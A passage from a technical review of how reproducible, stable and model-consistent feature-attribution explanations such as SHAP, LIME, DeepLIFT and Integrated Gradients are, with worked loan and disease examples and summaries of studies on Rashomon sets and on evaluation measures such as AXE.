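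The full procedure compares the top-ranked input with all the others, then the second with everything ranked below it, and so on, stopping at the first comparison that fails. Goldwasser and Hooker ran it 50 times on each of 30 cases per dataset and treated the most common ranking as correct. The error rate did not exceed the permitted level in any of their 60 settings.

If one keeps drawing samples until the test succeeds, each extra look at the results is another chance of a fluke. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often one looks, but it usually ran out of samples before it could put the top five inputs in order. StableSHAP discards the samples for any two inputs it could not rank and draws a new, larger batch for them, so the extra samples go to inputs whose ranking is in doubt. For one person in the census data, the top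 input never needed more than the initial 100 samples.

Neither algorithm can order an exact tie, but a partial ranking may be enough. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses partial rankings for a different kind of uncertainty, in the values that a decision tree returns at the ends of its branches. The score ranges of two inputs can overlap even if one input always scores higher, because their extremes may occur under different branch values, so it is better to compare the inputs under the same values. Two inputs that still cannot be separated may both rank above a third. For an applicant with x = (1, 1, 0.2), the conditional scores are (1, 1, 0.2), and the bank could safely report that both age columns outrank income without ranking the age columns against each other.

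Global scores have a further source of error because they average over a limited number of cases, and using more orders per case would not remove it. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for averages of SHAP score magnitudes, each raised to a chosen power, but leaves open how to test whether an input matters at all. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs such a test for the narrower problem of finding the characteristics that change how well a treatment works.

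### Honegger's three axioms

An earlier attempt treated reproducibility as one of several pass-or-fail tests. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, proposed three axioms:

- Identity: identical cases must have identical explanations.
- Separability: different cases must have different explanations.
- Stability: similar cases must have similar explanations.

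Honegger tested the axioms on LIME and SHAP, using house sales around Seattle and hourly records from 100 machines, some of which broke down. For separability, he looked for duplicate explanations. For stability, he checked whether the houses most similar to each house also tended to have the most similar explanations. For the machines, he clustered the explanations and checked whether cases with the same predicted type of failure ended up together.

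| Data and model | Cases | Identity met (LIME, SHAP) | Separability violations (LIME, SHAP) | Stability violations (LIME, SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, boosted trees | 5,355 | 0%, 100% | 134, 28 | 4, 0 |
| Machines, boosted trees | 218,115 | 0%, 100% | 22,163, 312 | 164, 316 |
| Machines, neural network | 5,456 | 0%, 100% | 0, 0 | 26, 2 |

The separability counts for houses come from about 28.7 million comparisons, so both rates are tiny.

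Honegger's identity results contain little information. LIME draws random cases, and Honegger counts having to fix the seed as a failure, so LIME was certain to score 0%. A method with rankings as repeatable as those Patel measured for LIME would still score 0%. SHAP scored 100% because its values were calculated exactly. Honegger used TreeSHAP for the trees, and describes SHAP in general as going through every combination of inputs. Kernel SHAP fails the identity axiom when it samples sets of inputs, as it did in reruns by Patel and by Goldwasser and Hooker.

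Separability is a doubtful requirement. Honegger makes an exception for irrelevant inputs, so two fraudulent transactions that differ only in the weather may share an explanation. But relevant inputs need an exception too. Suppose the fever model uses only whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. Two coughing patients at 39 and 40 degrees should get the same scores, because the model treats them identically. Tree models often treat different inputs identically, so some of the violations in the table may be correct explanations. Separability rules out a method that gives everyone the same explanation, but a method that returned random numbers would pass.

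Stability is more reasonable, but it should not apply where the model's output changes abruptly. For someone with a cough, a rise in temperature from 37.9 to 38.1 degrees raises the predicted risk from 0 to 80, and the explanation should change too. The version that requires similar explanations for everyone in the same class is harder to defend, since a bank may refuse one applicant for low income and another for age.

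None of the three axioms requires an explanation to depend on the model. A method that returned the applicant's own values as the scores would satisfy identity and separability and do very well on stability. Honegger grants that the axioms are not sufficient for a good explanation, but he still concludes from them that SHAP's explanations are more accurate than LIME's, which does not follow.

### Small changes to the case

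Stability and reproducibility are easy to confuse because both concern scores that change when they seemingly should not. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies only stability and assumes that the program calculates every value exactly. Removal-based methods score inputs by treating some of them as unknown. Examples include Shapley values and removing one input at a time.

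Let L be the steepest slope of the model, so that moving a case by a distance r changes the prediction by at most L·r. With a baseline or the marginal value function, v(S) is a prediction or an average of predictions, so it also changes by at most L·r. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such values, and it can change by at most 2L·r. Taking all d inputs together gives

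‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x'‖

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. For the conditional value function, L + 2BM replaces L. B is the largest size a prediction can have, and M limits how fast the distribution of the unknown inputs can change as the known ones change. If the inputs are independent, M is 0. If one is an exact copy of another, as in the loan example, no finite M exists and the guarantee disappears.

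The bounds are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. In model A, L is √5, so the bound allows the marginal scores to change by up to 0.77 when X1 rises by 0.1, but they actually change by 0.2. The bounds also give no guarantee for the conditional scores when inputs are copies, yet model A's conditional scores change smoothly with age. The bounds do not cover decision trees, whose outputs jump and so have no finite L. Flatter models probably have steadier explanations. Lin and colleagues found this with neural networks for wine quality and handwritten digits, where penalizing large weights during training made the Shapley values less sensitive to changes in the input.

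A method can be reproducible and still give very different scores for nearly identical inputs. For the earlier sine model, sin(n(x1 − x2))/n with n = 1000, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 at (1, 1) but about −0.05 at (1, 0.99), on every run. The bound limits the change in baseline Shapley values between those points to 0.04.

Sampling noise can also hide a real change. In another part of his experiment, Patel divided ages into ten equally wide bands and rounded each age to the midpoint of its band before passing it to the same forest. Kernel SHAP's score for age typically changed by 3.4 times its variation between runs. LIME's score typically changed by only 6% of its variation between runs. Patel could measure that change only because he used the same random draws before and after rounding, which two ordinary LIME runs would not share.

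### When the model's own output is random

So far the model has always returned the same prediction for the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change even if the prompt does not. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which Shapley axioms still hold despite this randomness. Their inputs are parts of a prompt, such as the symptoms in a question about a patient. To value a set of symptoms, they put only those symptoms in the prompt and measure how similar the model's answer is to its answer for the full list.

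Efficiency can fail if the program runs the model again each time it needs a value. With two symptoms, the value of knowing only symptom 1 enters that symptom's score with weight 1/2 and the other symptom's score with weight −1/2. The two terms cancel in the total if they use the same output. If the program runs the model twice and gets 0.8 for the first term and 0.6 for the second, an extra 0.1 remains. Caching, which stores the value of each set of symptoms and reuses it, prevents this error.

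| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Approximate number of calls with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Shapley within a sliding window of 3 | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Removing one input at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

In general, the number of calls grows as n·2ⁿ without a cache and as 2ⁿ with one. The sliding window keeps the cost down by varying only a few neighbouring inputs at a time and leaving the rest in the prompt. It breaks symmetry because an input's position in the list determines which windows it falls in. In the counterexample that Naudot and colleagues give, which has four inputs and a window of 2, two inputs are interchangeable, but running their algorithm gives them scores of 1 and 0.75. (The paper prints 1/2 and 1/4, which do not match the algorithm, though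 the conclusion is the same.)

The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker than they look because, as Naudot and colleagues point out, these axioms apply only if the measured values happen to be equal. A symptom that has no effect on the model's answers can still get a score other than 0, because the values with and without it come from separate answers, which may well differ. Caching does not prevent this. It makes the scores consistent with one stored set of answers, but a new run with an empty cache can produce different scores. Naudot and colleagues also warn that a cache may make the model seem less random than it is.

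Averaging several answers for each set of inputs reduces the noise but takes proportionally more calls. The attributions still won't satisfy the efficiency axiom if the program draws new answers each time. Storing and reusing the averages would satisfy the axiom as well as reduce the noise. With 10 inputs and 20 answers per set, explaining one response this way would take about 20,000 calls.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with its randomness set low, and compared each method's scores with those from the uncached Shapley calculation. The cached version stayed closest as the number of symptoms varied, while removing one symptom at a time gave more erratic results. But the uncached calculation is itself random, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even between two runs of the same method.

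## Should two models that predict the same get the same explanation?

The competing bank reads an applicant's age from the birthdate column and still makes the same decision as the first bank every time. Whether its explanations should match too depends on what it means to "predict the same". The demand for matching explanations has three versions, each covering more pairs of models than the one before:

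- Implementation invariance covers models that return the same output for every conceivable input.
- Cross-model consistency covers models that agree on every case in real data.
- The third version covers models that are merely about equally accurate.

No method that satisfies efficiency can always give equally accurate models the same explanation. Such models may err on different people, so one could predict 3 for an applicant and another could predict 2. If both models predict 0 on average, efficiency requires her attribution scores to add up to 3 under the first and 2 under the second.

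As with Honegger's axioms, a method could also meet all three demands by ignoring the model and returning the applicant's own values.

### Different networks, same function

A neural network may be able to represent the same function with several sets of weights, and the random starting point of training can determine which set it ends up with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attributions should not depend on which weights the network learns, a requirement they call implementation invariance.

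Any exact method that uses only a model's outputs gives the same explanation for two models that always predict the same. This includes the Shapley value with any of the value functions above. Methods that use only slopes also pass this test, because models that compute the same function have the same slopes. Methods that pass credit back through the network one layer at a time, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can give different explanations.

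These methods exist because a slope can miss an input's effect. The function 1 − max(1 − x, 0) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a score based on that slope gives x no credit, even though x caused the whole rise from the baseline. DeepLIFT instead measures how much each neuron's input and output change between the baseline and the case being explained, and divides the change in output by the change in input.

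The trouble is that the result depends on how the network arranges its steps. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks:

Network 1: max( max(x1, 0) − 1 − max(x2, 0), 0 )

Network 2: max( max(x1 − 1, 0) − max(x2, 0), 0 )

Both return 0 when x1 is below 1, and above that they are plainly the same. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. Working through DeepLIFT's standard rule gives:

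- In network 1, the sum inside the outer neuron rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. x1 adds 3 to that sum and x2 subtracts 1, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
- In network 2, the sum rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. x1 now adds 2 and x2 subtracts 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both models. Sundararajan and colleagues say DeepLIFT and LRP fail because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of this kind. The inequality they print is actually an equality, because the middle terms cancel, but their counterexample is still correct. The chain rule fails only when a neuron combines several inputs, as the outer neuron does here.

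Both pairs of DeepLIFT scores add up to 1, so checking efficiency would not reveal the problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that DeepLIFT, LRP and Integrated Gradients all preserve a total in this way and differ only in how they distribute it. DeepLIFT's distribution depends on the learned weights. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives this dependence as the reason DeepLIFT may also treat redundant inputs differently.

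Two models that compute the same function can get very different explanations. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test on VGG19, an image classifier, rearranged so that each output had no connection to most of the image. Adding a layer that left the function unchanged made one version of LRP move nearly all the credit to the disconnected parts. That version gives credit only to neurons that push the output up. If one neuron adds 100 and another subtracts 100, the output stays the same but the first neuron gets credit. The added layer was designed to cause this failure, so the test is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary networks.

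Decision trees can have the same problem. One version of TreeSHAP handles an unknown input by averaging over the tree's branches, weighted by how many training cases went down each. Take the first disease model, which returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and suppose that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 10% have only fever, 10% have only cough and 40% have neither. The average output is 32. If the tree asks about fever first, then:

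- knowing only about the fever leads down the fever branch, where 80% of patients cough, for a value of 64;
- knowing only about the cough leaves the first question open, and half of all patients have a fever, for a value of 40.

Fever scores (32 + 40)/2 = 36 and cough scores (8 + 16)/2 = 12. A tree that splits on cough first computes the same function, but the scores swap. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, noticed this bias towards early splits in a random forest.

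### Three banks, one set of decisions

Now add two banks to the loan example. Model B is X1 + X2 + X3, and model C, the competing bank's, is 2·X2 + X3. Since X1 = X2 for every real applicant, models A, B and C always agree. Here are their scores for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), along with their predictions for an impossible applicant at (1, −1, 1), whose two age columns disagree:

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1, 1) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores | Prediction at (1, −1, 1) |
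|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2·X1 + X3 | 3 | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| B: X1 + X2 + X3 | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| C: 2·X2 + X3 | 3 | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |

The last column shows that the three models are different functions, so implementation invariance does not apply to them. They differ only on impossible applicants, who affect the marginal scores but not the conditional ones. Every conditional v(S) is therefore the same for all three models, and so are the conditional Shapley values.

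Frye and colleagues make the general argument. If some equation holds throughout the data, anyone can add a multiple of it to a model without changing a single real prediction. Here the equation is X1 − X2 = 0, and subtracting c times its left side from model A gives

f = (2 − c)·X1 + c·X2 + X3

with marginal scores of 2 − c, c and 1. Setting c to 0, 1 and 2 gives models A, B and C. Setting it to −10 gives 12·X1 − 10·X2 + X3, which treats every real applicant exactly as model A does and has marginal scores of (12, −10, 1). So real predictions fix only the total for the two age columns, and the split could be anything.

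Conditional scores are certain to match only if the models agree exactly. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a mistyped birthdate, so mismatched columns are rare but do occur. If a bank changes its model's output by 1,000 for only those applicants, the conditional value of X1 changes by 1. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) warns that such changes make both kinds of score open to manipulation. The danger seems smaller for models that return probabilities, because their output can change by at most 1. In this example, that would change the value by at most 0.001.

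### How lasso and ridge regression produce such pairs

Nobody has to design models like these on purpose. When a bank fits a linear model with coefficients b1 and b2 on two identical columns, the prediction error depends only on b1 + b2. Penalised regressions add a cost for large coefficients. The lasso charges for |b1| + |b2|, and ridge regression charges for b1² + b2². If the coefficients must total 2, the costs are:

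| Split of the total | Lasso cost | Ridge cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (model A) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 (model B) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 (model C) | 2 | 4 |

Ridge regression therefore picks model B, while the lasso penalizes both models equally. Zou and Hastie prove this for identical predictors in general in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005). Any strictly convex penalty gives identical predictors equal coefficients, while the lasso allows any split of their combined coefficient that keeps their signs the same. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the lasso's predictions are unique even when its coefficients are not.

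The order of the columns in the bank's spreadsheet may determine which split it gets. Breheny, of the University of Iowa, points out in lecture notes that a common fitting procedure, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, gives different lasso estimates depending on the order of the inputs. With the coefficients starting at zero, the procedure arrives at model A if X1 comes first and model C if X2 does.

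The penalties also shrink the coefficients a little, so the predictions of a lasso fit and a ridge fit differ slightly. Suppose repayment follows 2·age + income plus noise, and the penalty has a weight of 0.02 against the mean squared error. With plenty of data, the lasso can return 1.99·X1 + 0.99·X3, while ridge regression returns 0.99·X1 + 0.99·X2 + 0.98·X3. Our applicant gets 2.98 from the lasso and 2.96 from ridge. The marginal score of the birthdate is 0 for the lasso and 0.99 for ridge.

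The same problem arises with real inputs, which are rarely exact copies of each other. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) reports several lasso solutions on almost every dataset tried, with accuracy on held-out cases typically varying by only about 1% between them. These solutions are about equally accurate but may give different predictions on individual cases, so the third demand applies to them, not the second.

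### Reasons to want matching explanations

Two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, though the person affected might expect the same ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. It reports that models with identical predictions credit different inputs in over a third of cases. A court that switched from one model to the other would change its stated reasons without changing its decision. This matters because convictions and age mean different things to the defendant. It would hardly matter with age and birthdate, which mean the same thing to the applicant and have scores that add up to 2 under every model.

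Scientists have a stronger reason to want the same explanation for two models that predict the same. Chen and colleagues argue that many models can represent the same natural process equally well, so a biologist doesn't care which one the software fit. Frye and colleagues add that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs in S, so the scores describe the world.

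They tested this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. For comparison, they fitted a separate forest to each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The single forest's conditional scores were close to these measurements. But conditional distributions are easy to estimate with ten yes-or-no inputs, and a scientist with a poor model would have no guarantee of a similar match.

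The scientist may also have a faster way to get what they want. In the gene experiment, preparing the conditional scores took Chen and colleagues six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds and found the causal genes about as well.

Another reason is that marginal scores depend on impossible cases. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that a model can get very misleading marginal scores even if it matches the truth perfectly on real data. Frye and colleagues demonstrate a related failure with 10,000 artificial cases of 20 readings each. In normal cases, all 20 readings cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five cluster around the opposite value from the rest.

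The model found every outlier, and a correct explanation would give the five highest scores to those five readings. The marginal scores failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes readings from different cases, and the mixtures are outliers too. This was a hard test for marginal scores because the model was designed solely to react to unusual combinations.

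Matching explanations could also make it harder to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The global marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both versions. An auditor who looked only at the marginal scores could think the second version was fairer, although it treated men and women almost exactly as before.

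### Reasons to want different explanations

Inputs that are impossible now may occur later. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's birthdate so that her standardised age drops by 1, model A's prediction stays the same and model C's falls by 2. If the bank stops collecting birthdates, only model A keeps working. An engineer would want to know about this difference in advance. The marginal scores show it, but the conditional scores don't, because they are (1, 1, 1) for both models.

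The applicant may also care, because if she finds an error in her birthdate record, correcting it will help her at only one of the two banks. She may want the reasons so that she can change the decision, which weakens the argument that the same decision should come with the same reasons.

In the census experiment, the conditional score for sex doesn't show whether a model uses the sex column, because conditional scores also credit unused inputs, as they did with body mass index. Whether a model uses a column is a separate question from whether its decisions vary with that column, and a discrimination case could depend on either. It therefore makes sense to report both scores and explain what each one measures.

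For most uses of explanations, Chen and colleagues favor being faithful to the model, with scientific discovery as the main exception. Yeh and colleagues instead propose a single value function that accounts for both the model and the density of the data, and prove that it is the only one that satisfies their own axioms. Changes to the model where data are sparse have little effect on its explanations, so the engineer would get no warning about model C from it either. It also does not satisfy some of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi require.

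Getting the same scores for different models is also poor evidence that the scores are right. A popular method for estimating conditional values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, trains a second model to predict the first model's output from a subset of the inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if this second model fits its training data perfectly, it reproduces the method of counting exact matches, which wrongly gave each input a score of 2 for the applicant at (1, 1, 4). It would make the same mistake for models A, B and C.

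### AXE and its conflicting principles

The same dispute affects how researchers grade explanations. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for any measure of an explanation's quality:

- Local contextualization: explanations should depend on the case.
- Model relativism: explanations should depend on the model.
- On-manifold evaluation: explanations of real cases should not depend on how the model behaves away from real data.

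They then propose AXE, a measure based on the idea that a good explanation helps people predict what the model will do. For each case, AXE takes the n inputs with the largest scores and finds the k other cases closest on those inputs alone. It predicts the model's output for the case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The final mark is the share of cases it predicts correctly.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on an attack that Slack and colleagues devised in 2019. The attacker builds a model that decides real cases by race or sex but uses a harmless input for the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation names the harmless input. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from credit and criminal justice data and used AXE to grade handmade explanations that each named one input. For all ten models, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute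 higher (0.955 to 1) than those that named the harmless input (0.68 to 0.77).

Two older measures did worse. One changes the highest-ranked inputs slightly and checks that the prediction changes a lot, and it was wrong three times. The other changes the lowest-ranked inputs and checks that the prediction barely changes, and it was wrong seven times. Both measures run the model on artificial cases, where the attacker has tampered with it. But the test was also easy for AXE, because the protected attribute alone determined nearly all of the models' real decisions.

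Rawal and colleagues also criticise measures that compare an explanation's ranking of the inputs with the ranking given by a linear model's coefficients. Such measures treat coefficients of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) alike, although the first model hardly uses its second input. AXE avoids part of this problem because its marks depend on the model's predictions. However, it uses only the ranking of an explanation's scores, so for any given model it would give the same mark to explanations of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98).

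More seriously, model relativism and on-manifold evaluation can conflict. Suppose that each bank approves applicants whose prediction is above 0, and that age and income are normally distributed. With many neighbours, an explanation that always names X1 as the top input gets an AXE mark of about 0.85, as does one that always names X2. One that always names X3 gets 0.65. These marks are the same for models A, B and C, because AXE uses only the data, the predictions and the explanations. AXE can therefore detect that age matters more than income, but not which age column a bank uses.

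On-manifold evaluation requires this result. Whether model relativism forbids it depends on how the principle is worded. The 2025 version required only that a measure not always favour the same explanation when the model changes, and AXE satisfies that because different predictions lead to different scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles to models that make similar predictions and sets a stronger requirement, that a measure should favour different explanations for two such models if they work differently inside.

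They reconcile the principles by saying that explanations should match when two models share the same internal mechanism and differ only away from real data. But models A and C differ only away from real data and have different mechanisms, since they use different columns. One principle then requires different explanations and the other requires the same one. In such cases, AXE always follows on-manifold evaluation.

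This limits how well AXE can help detect discrimination. If a harmless input were almost a copy of sex in the data, AXE would score an explanation highly whether it named sex or the harmless input, regardless of which one the model used. An auditor could find out which one it used by running the model on cases where the two inputs disagree, but on-manifold evaluation rules out such evidence.

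## How far do explanations differ between equally accurate models?

Models A, B and C give every real applicant the same prediction. In practice, competing models with about the same accuracy rarely agree that closely. When they disagree about an applicant, efficiency rules out identical scores for that applicant. The remaining questions are how far apart the scores are and where the differences come from.

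### Which models count as equally accurate?

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but describe it differently. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

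R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models, and loss(f) is the average error of f over the population. ε is the tolerance, and f_ref is a reference model chosen in advance, such as the one a bank already uses. The best model in the class would be the natural reference, but it is unknown. Using any other model in the class as the reference gives a set that contains the one the best model would give.

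Suppose repayment is 2·age + income plus noise with a variance of 1. The model a·X1 + b·X2 + c·X3 then has an expected squared error of

1 + (a + b − 2)² + (c − 1)²

With the best model as the reference and a tolerance of 0.05, a + b must be within about 0.22 of 2, and c within about 0.22 of 1. A smaller tolerance narrows both ranges but never restricts how the sum is split between a and b, so 12·X1 − 10·X2 + X3 is always in the set. More data would not determine the split either.

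Nobody can list every good model in a large class, so researchers train a limited number and keep the good ones. Three recent studies do this with different aims. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares several types of model on the same data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, train the same type of network many times with different random seeds. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, check whether models with different explanations also behave differently.

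| Study | Candidates | Rule for keeping a model | Cases compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | 5 types of model per dataset | No tolerance stated; average accuracies run from 0.792 to 0.827 | All five models predict the same class |
| Apicella and colleagues | 100 networks per setting | Accuracy within ε of the best of the 100, for ε from 0.001 to 0.03 | Both networks predict the same class |
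| Spieker and colleagues | 85 models from 6 families | Squared error within 15% of the lowest | All test cases used |

These rules can determine the result. The linear model in the first study is on average 0.035 less accurate than the best tree model, so it would fall outside even the loosest tolerance in the second. In the third study, all the models kept were built from decision trees, so their explanations could not be compared with those of other model families.

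### Differences between model families

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared explanations of five models' predictions on 24 datasets with between 4 and 856 inputs. Four of the models were collections of decision trees: a random forest and three boosted models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The fifth was logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds. All five predicted the same class in about 68% of test cases. For those cases, the study ranked each model's inputs by SHAP score and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed. A smaller follow-up added neural networks.

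| Pair of models | Correlation, main study | Correlation, follow-up | Share of follow-up pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | – | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.676 | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | – | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.415 | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | – | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | – | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The main study made 93,510 comparisons. On 23 of the 24 datasets, tree models agreed significantly more with each other than with logistic regression. So the type of model matters, though there are several possible reasons why.

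One reason explanations differ between equally accurate models is that the models agree only on the class. Suppose one bank uses 2·age + income, another uses age + 2·income, and both approve anyone above 0. Both approve our applicant, but age ranks first in the first bank's explanation and income ranks first in the second's. These explanations should differ because the banks use different rules.

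The way the study calculated the scores may also have contributed to the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. It used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two may treat unknown inputs differently. When the study used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. The paper's explanation is that LIME fits a linear model around each case, which makes different models look more alike. That is plausible, but using one method for every model may also have narrowed the gap.

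How much explanations appear to differ also depends on how agreement is measured. In the example of the defendant, the main reason changes from prior convictions to age. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two rankings, but the weights it lists give about 0.66. Because 0.66 is above the study's threshold of 0.5, the change would not count as substantial disagreement, although the defendant might well consider it substantial. Conversely, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of their top three inputs, which can happen when only the third and fourth inputs swap places.

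In explanations for 200 people in the census data, the top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. Only the logistic regression list would alarm an auditor looking for sex discrimination. But the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it carries much of the same information as sex. Some of the disagreement between model families may therefore come from correlated inputs, as with age and birthdate.

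The paper also offers a proof that the gap between families persists with unlimited data if the effect of one input depends on another. A linear model's marginal score for education cannot depend on experience, whereas a tree model's can, which is a good reason to expect some differences. However, the proof requires tree models with the same predictions to end up with the same rankings, and copied inputs are a counterexample. One tree can split on age and another on birthdate, and their predictions will match for every real applicant, however much data there is. If their scores are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), as for models A and C, the correlation between their rankings is −1.

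### Differences between random seeds

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds, to separate the effect of model type from that of training randomness. Their rankings had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap, but the seeds probably had no effect. XGBoost uses random numbers mainly to sample rows and columns, and by default it trains on all of them, so the study was probably comparing identical models.

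Neural networks are a better test because their training starts from random weights. In the follow-up, the explanations for two networks were only slightly more similar to each other than to the explanations for trees or linear models.

Apicella and colleagues studied what causes this variation. They trained networks on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two sets of images. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in separate groups of 100 networks. In a fourth group, they varied all three. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class, they measured what share of the highest-scoring inputs the two had in common, with cutoffs from the top 5% to the top 25%.

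On the tabular data, explanations generally differed most when the networks differed only in initial weights or in all three of initial weights, data order and dropout. Changing only the data order or the dropout left explanations more alike. The pattern was much the same for four attribution methods. Two of these, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, depend only on the function a network computes, so the networks had learned different functions, not just different weights for the same function.

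For images, overlap hardly changed as the tolerance rose from 0.001 to 0.03, so keeping only the most accurate networks would not have made the explanations much more similar. A large Rashomon set also does not imply large disagreement. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights made accuracy vary more, so it tended to produce the smallest sets, but it also tended to produce the least similar explanations.

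The source of randomness mattered less for images. The reason could equally be the data or the different kind of network that Apicella and colleagues used for images, and the experiment does not separate the two. They suggest that chance overlap may be more likely for images, since the top 10% of inputs in one of their image datasets is about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share about 10% of their members on average, however many inputs there are.

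If a bank retrains a neural network on the same data, the reasons it gives an applicant can change even when the decision stays the same. The bank can fix the random seed, but it would have no particular reason to prefer the explanations from that seed.

### Do different explanations mean different behaviour?

Two models can have different scores even if they behave differently only for impossible applicants, as models A and C do. Spieker and colleagues tested whether models respond to changes in their inputs as the scores suggest. They borrowed metamorphic testing from software engineering, where testers who do not know the right output check whether outputs relate to each other as they should.

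The models predicted California house prices from 8 inputs and red wine quality from 11. When two models had different top inputs for the same case, they passed the test only if each responded more strongly than the other to its own top input. With SHAP, the top inputs differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. Of those comparisons, 76% failed the test for houses and 66% for wine. If a coin flip decided whether each model met its condition, 75% would fail, because both models must meet theirs.

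Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method and not from the models. Near ties could produce the same result. Take an applicant with a standardised age of 1 and income of 2.1:

- The model 2·age + 0.9·income gives scores of 2 and 1.89, so age ranks first.
- The model 2.05·age + income gives scores of 2.05 and 2.1, so income ranks first.

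The second model responds more strongly to both inputs, so this pair fails the test even though every score is exactly right. This happens because the scores depend on how far the applicant is from the average, while the test shifts every input by the same amount. So a failure shows that a change of top input is a poor guide to how the models differ in sensitivity, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the SHAP scores were wrong for either model.

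With LIME, the top inputs differed in only 3% of comparisons for houses and almost none for wine. Spieker and colleagues warn that LIME may be hiding real differences between the models. But its rankings matched each model's responses slightly better than SHAP's, with average correlations of 0.71 against 0.63 for houses and 0.31 against 0.29 for wine. These figures come from 50 test cases per dataset and only tree-based models, so they are weak evidence about disagreement between model families.

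### Reporting the range

A simple response to disagreement is to measure it for each case. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes averaging the correlation between explanations over all pairs of good models. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These cut-offs were chosen on the same data, so they may work less well on other data. Also, when the average is low, the bank can tell the applicant only that its explanation is unreliable.

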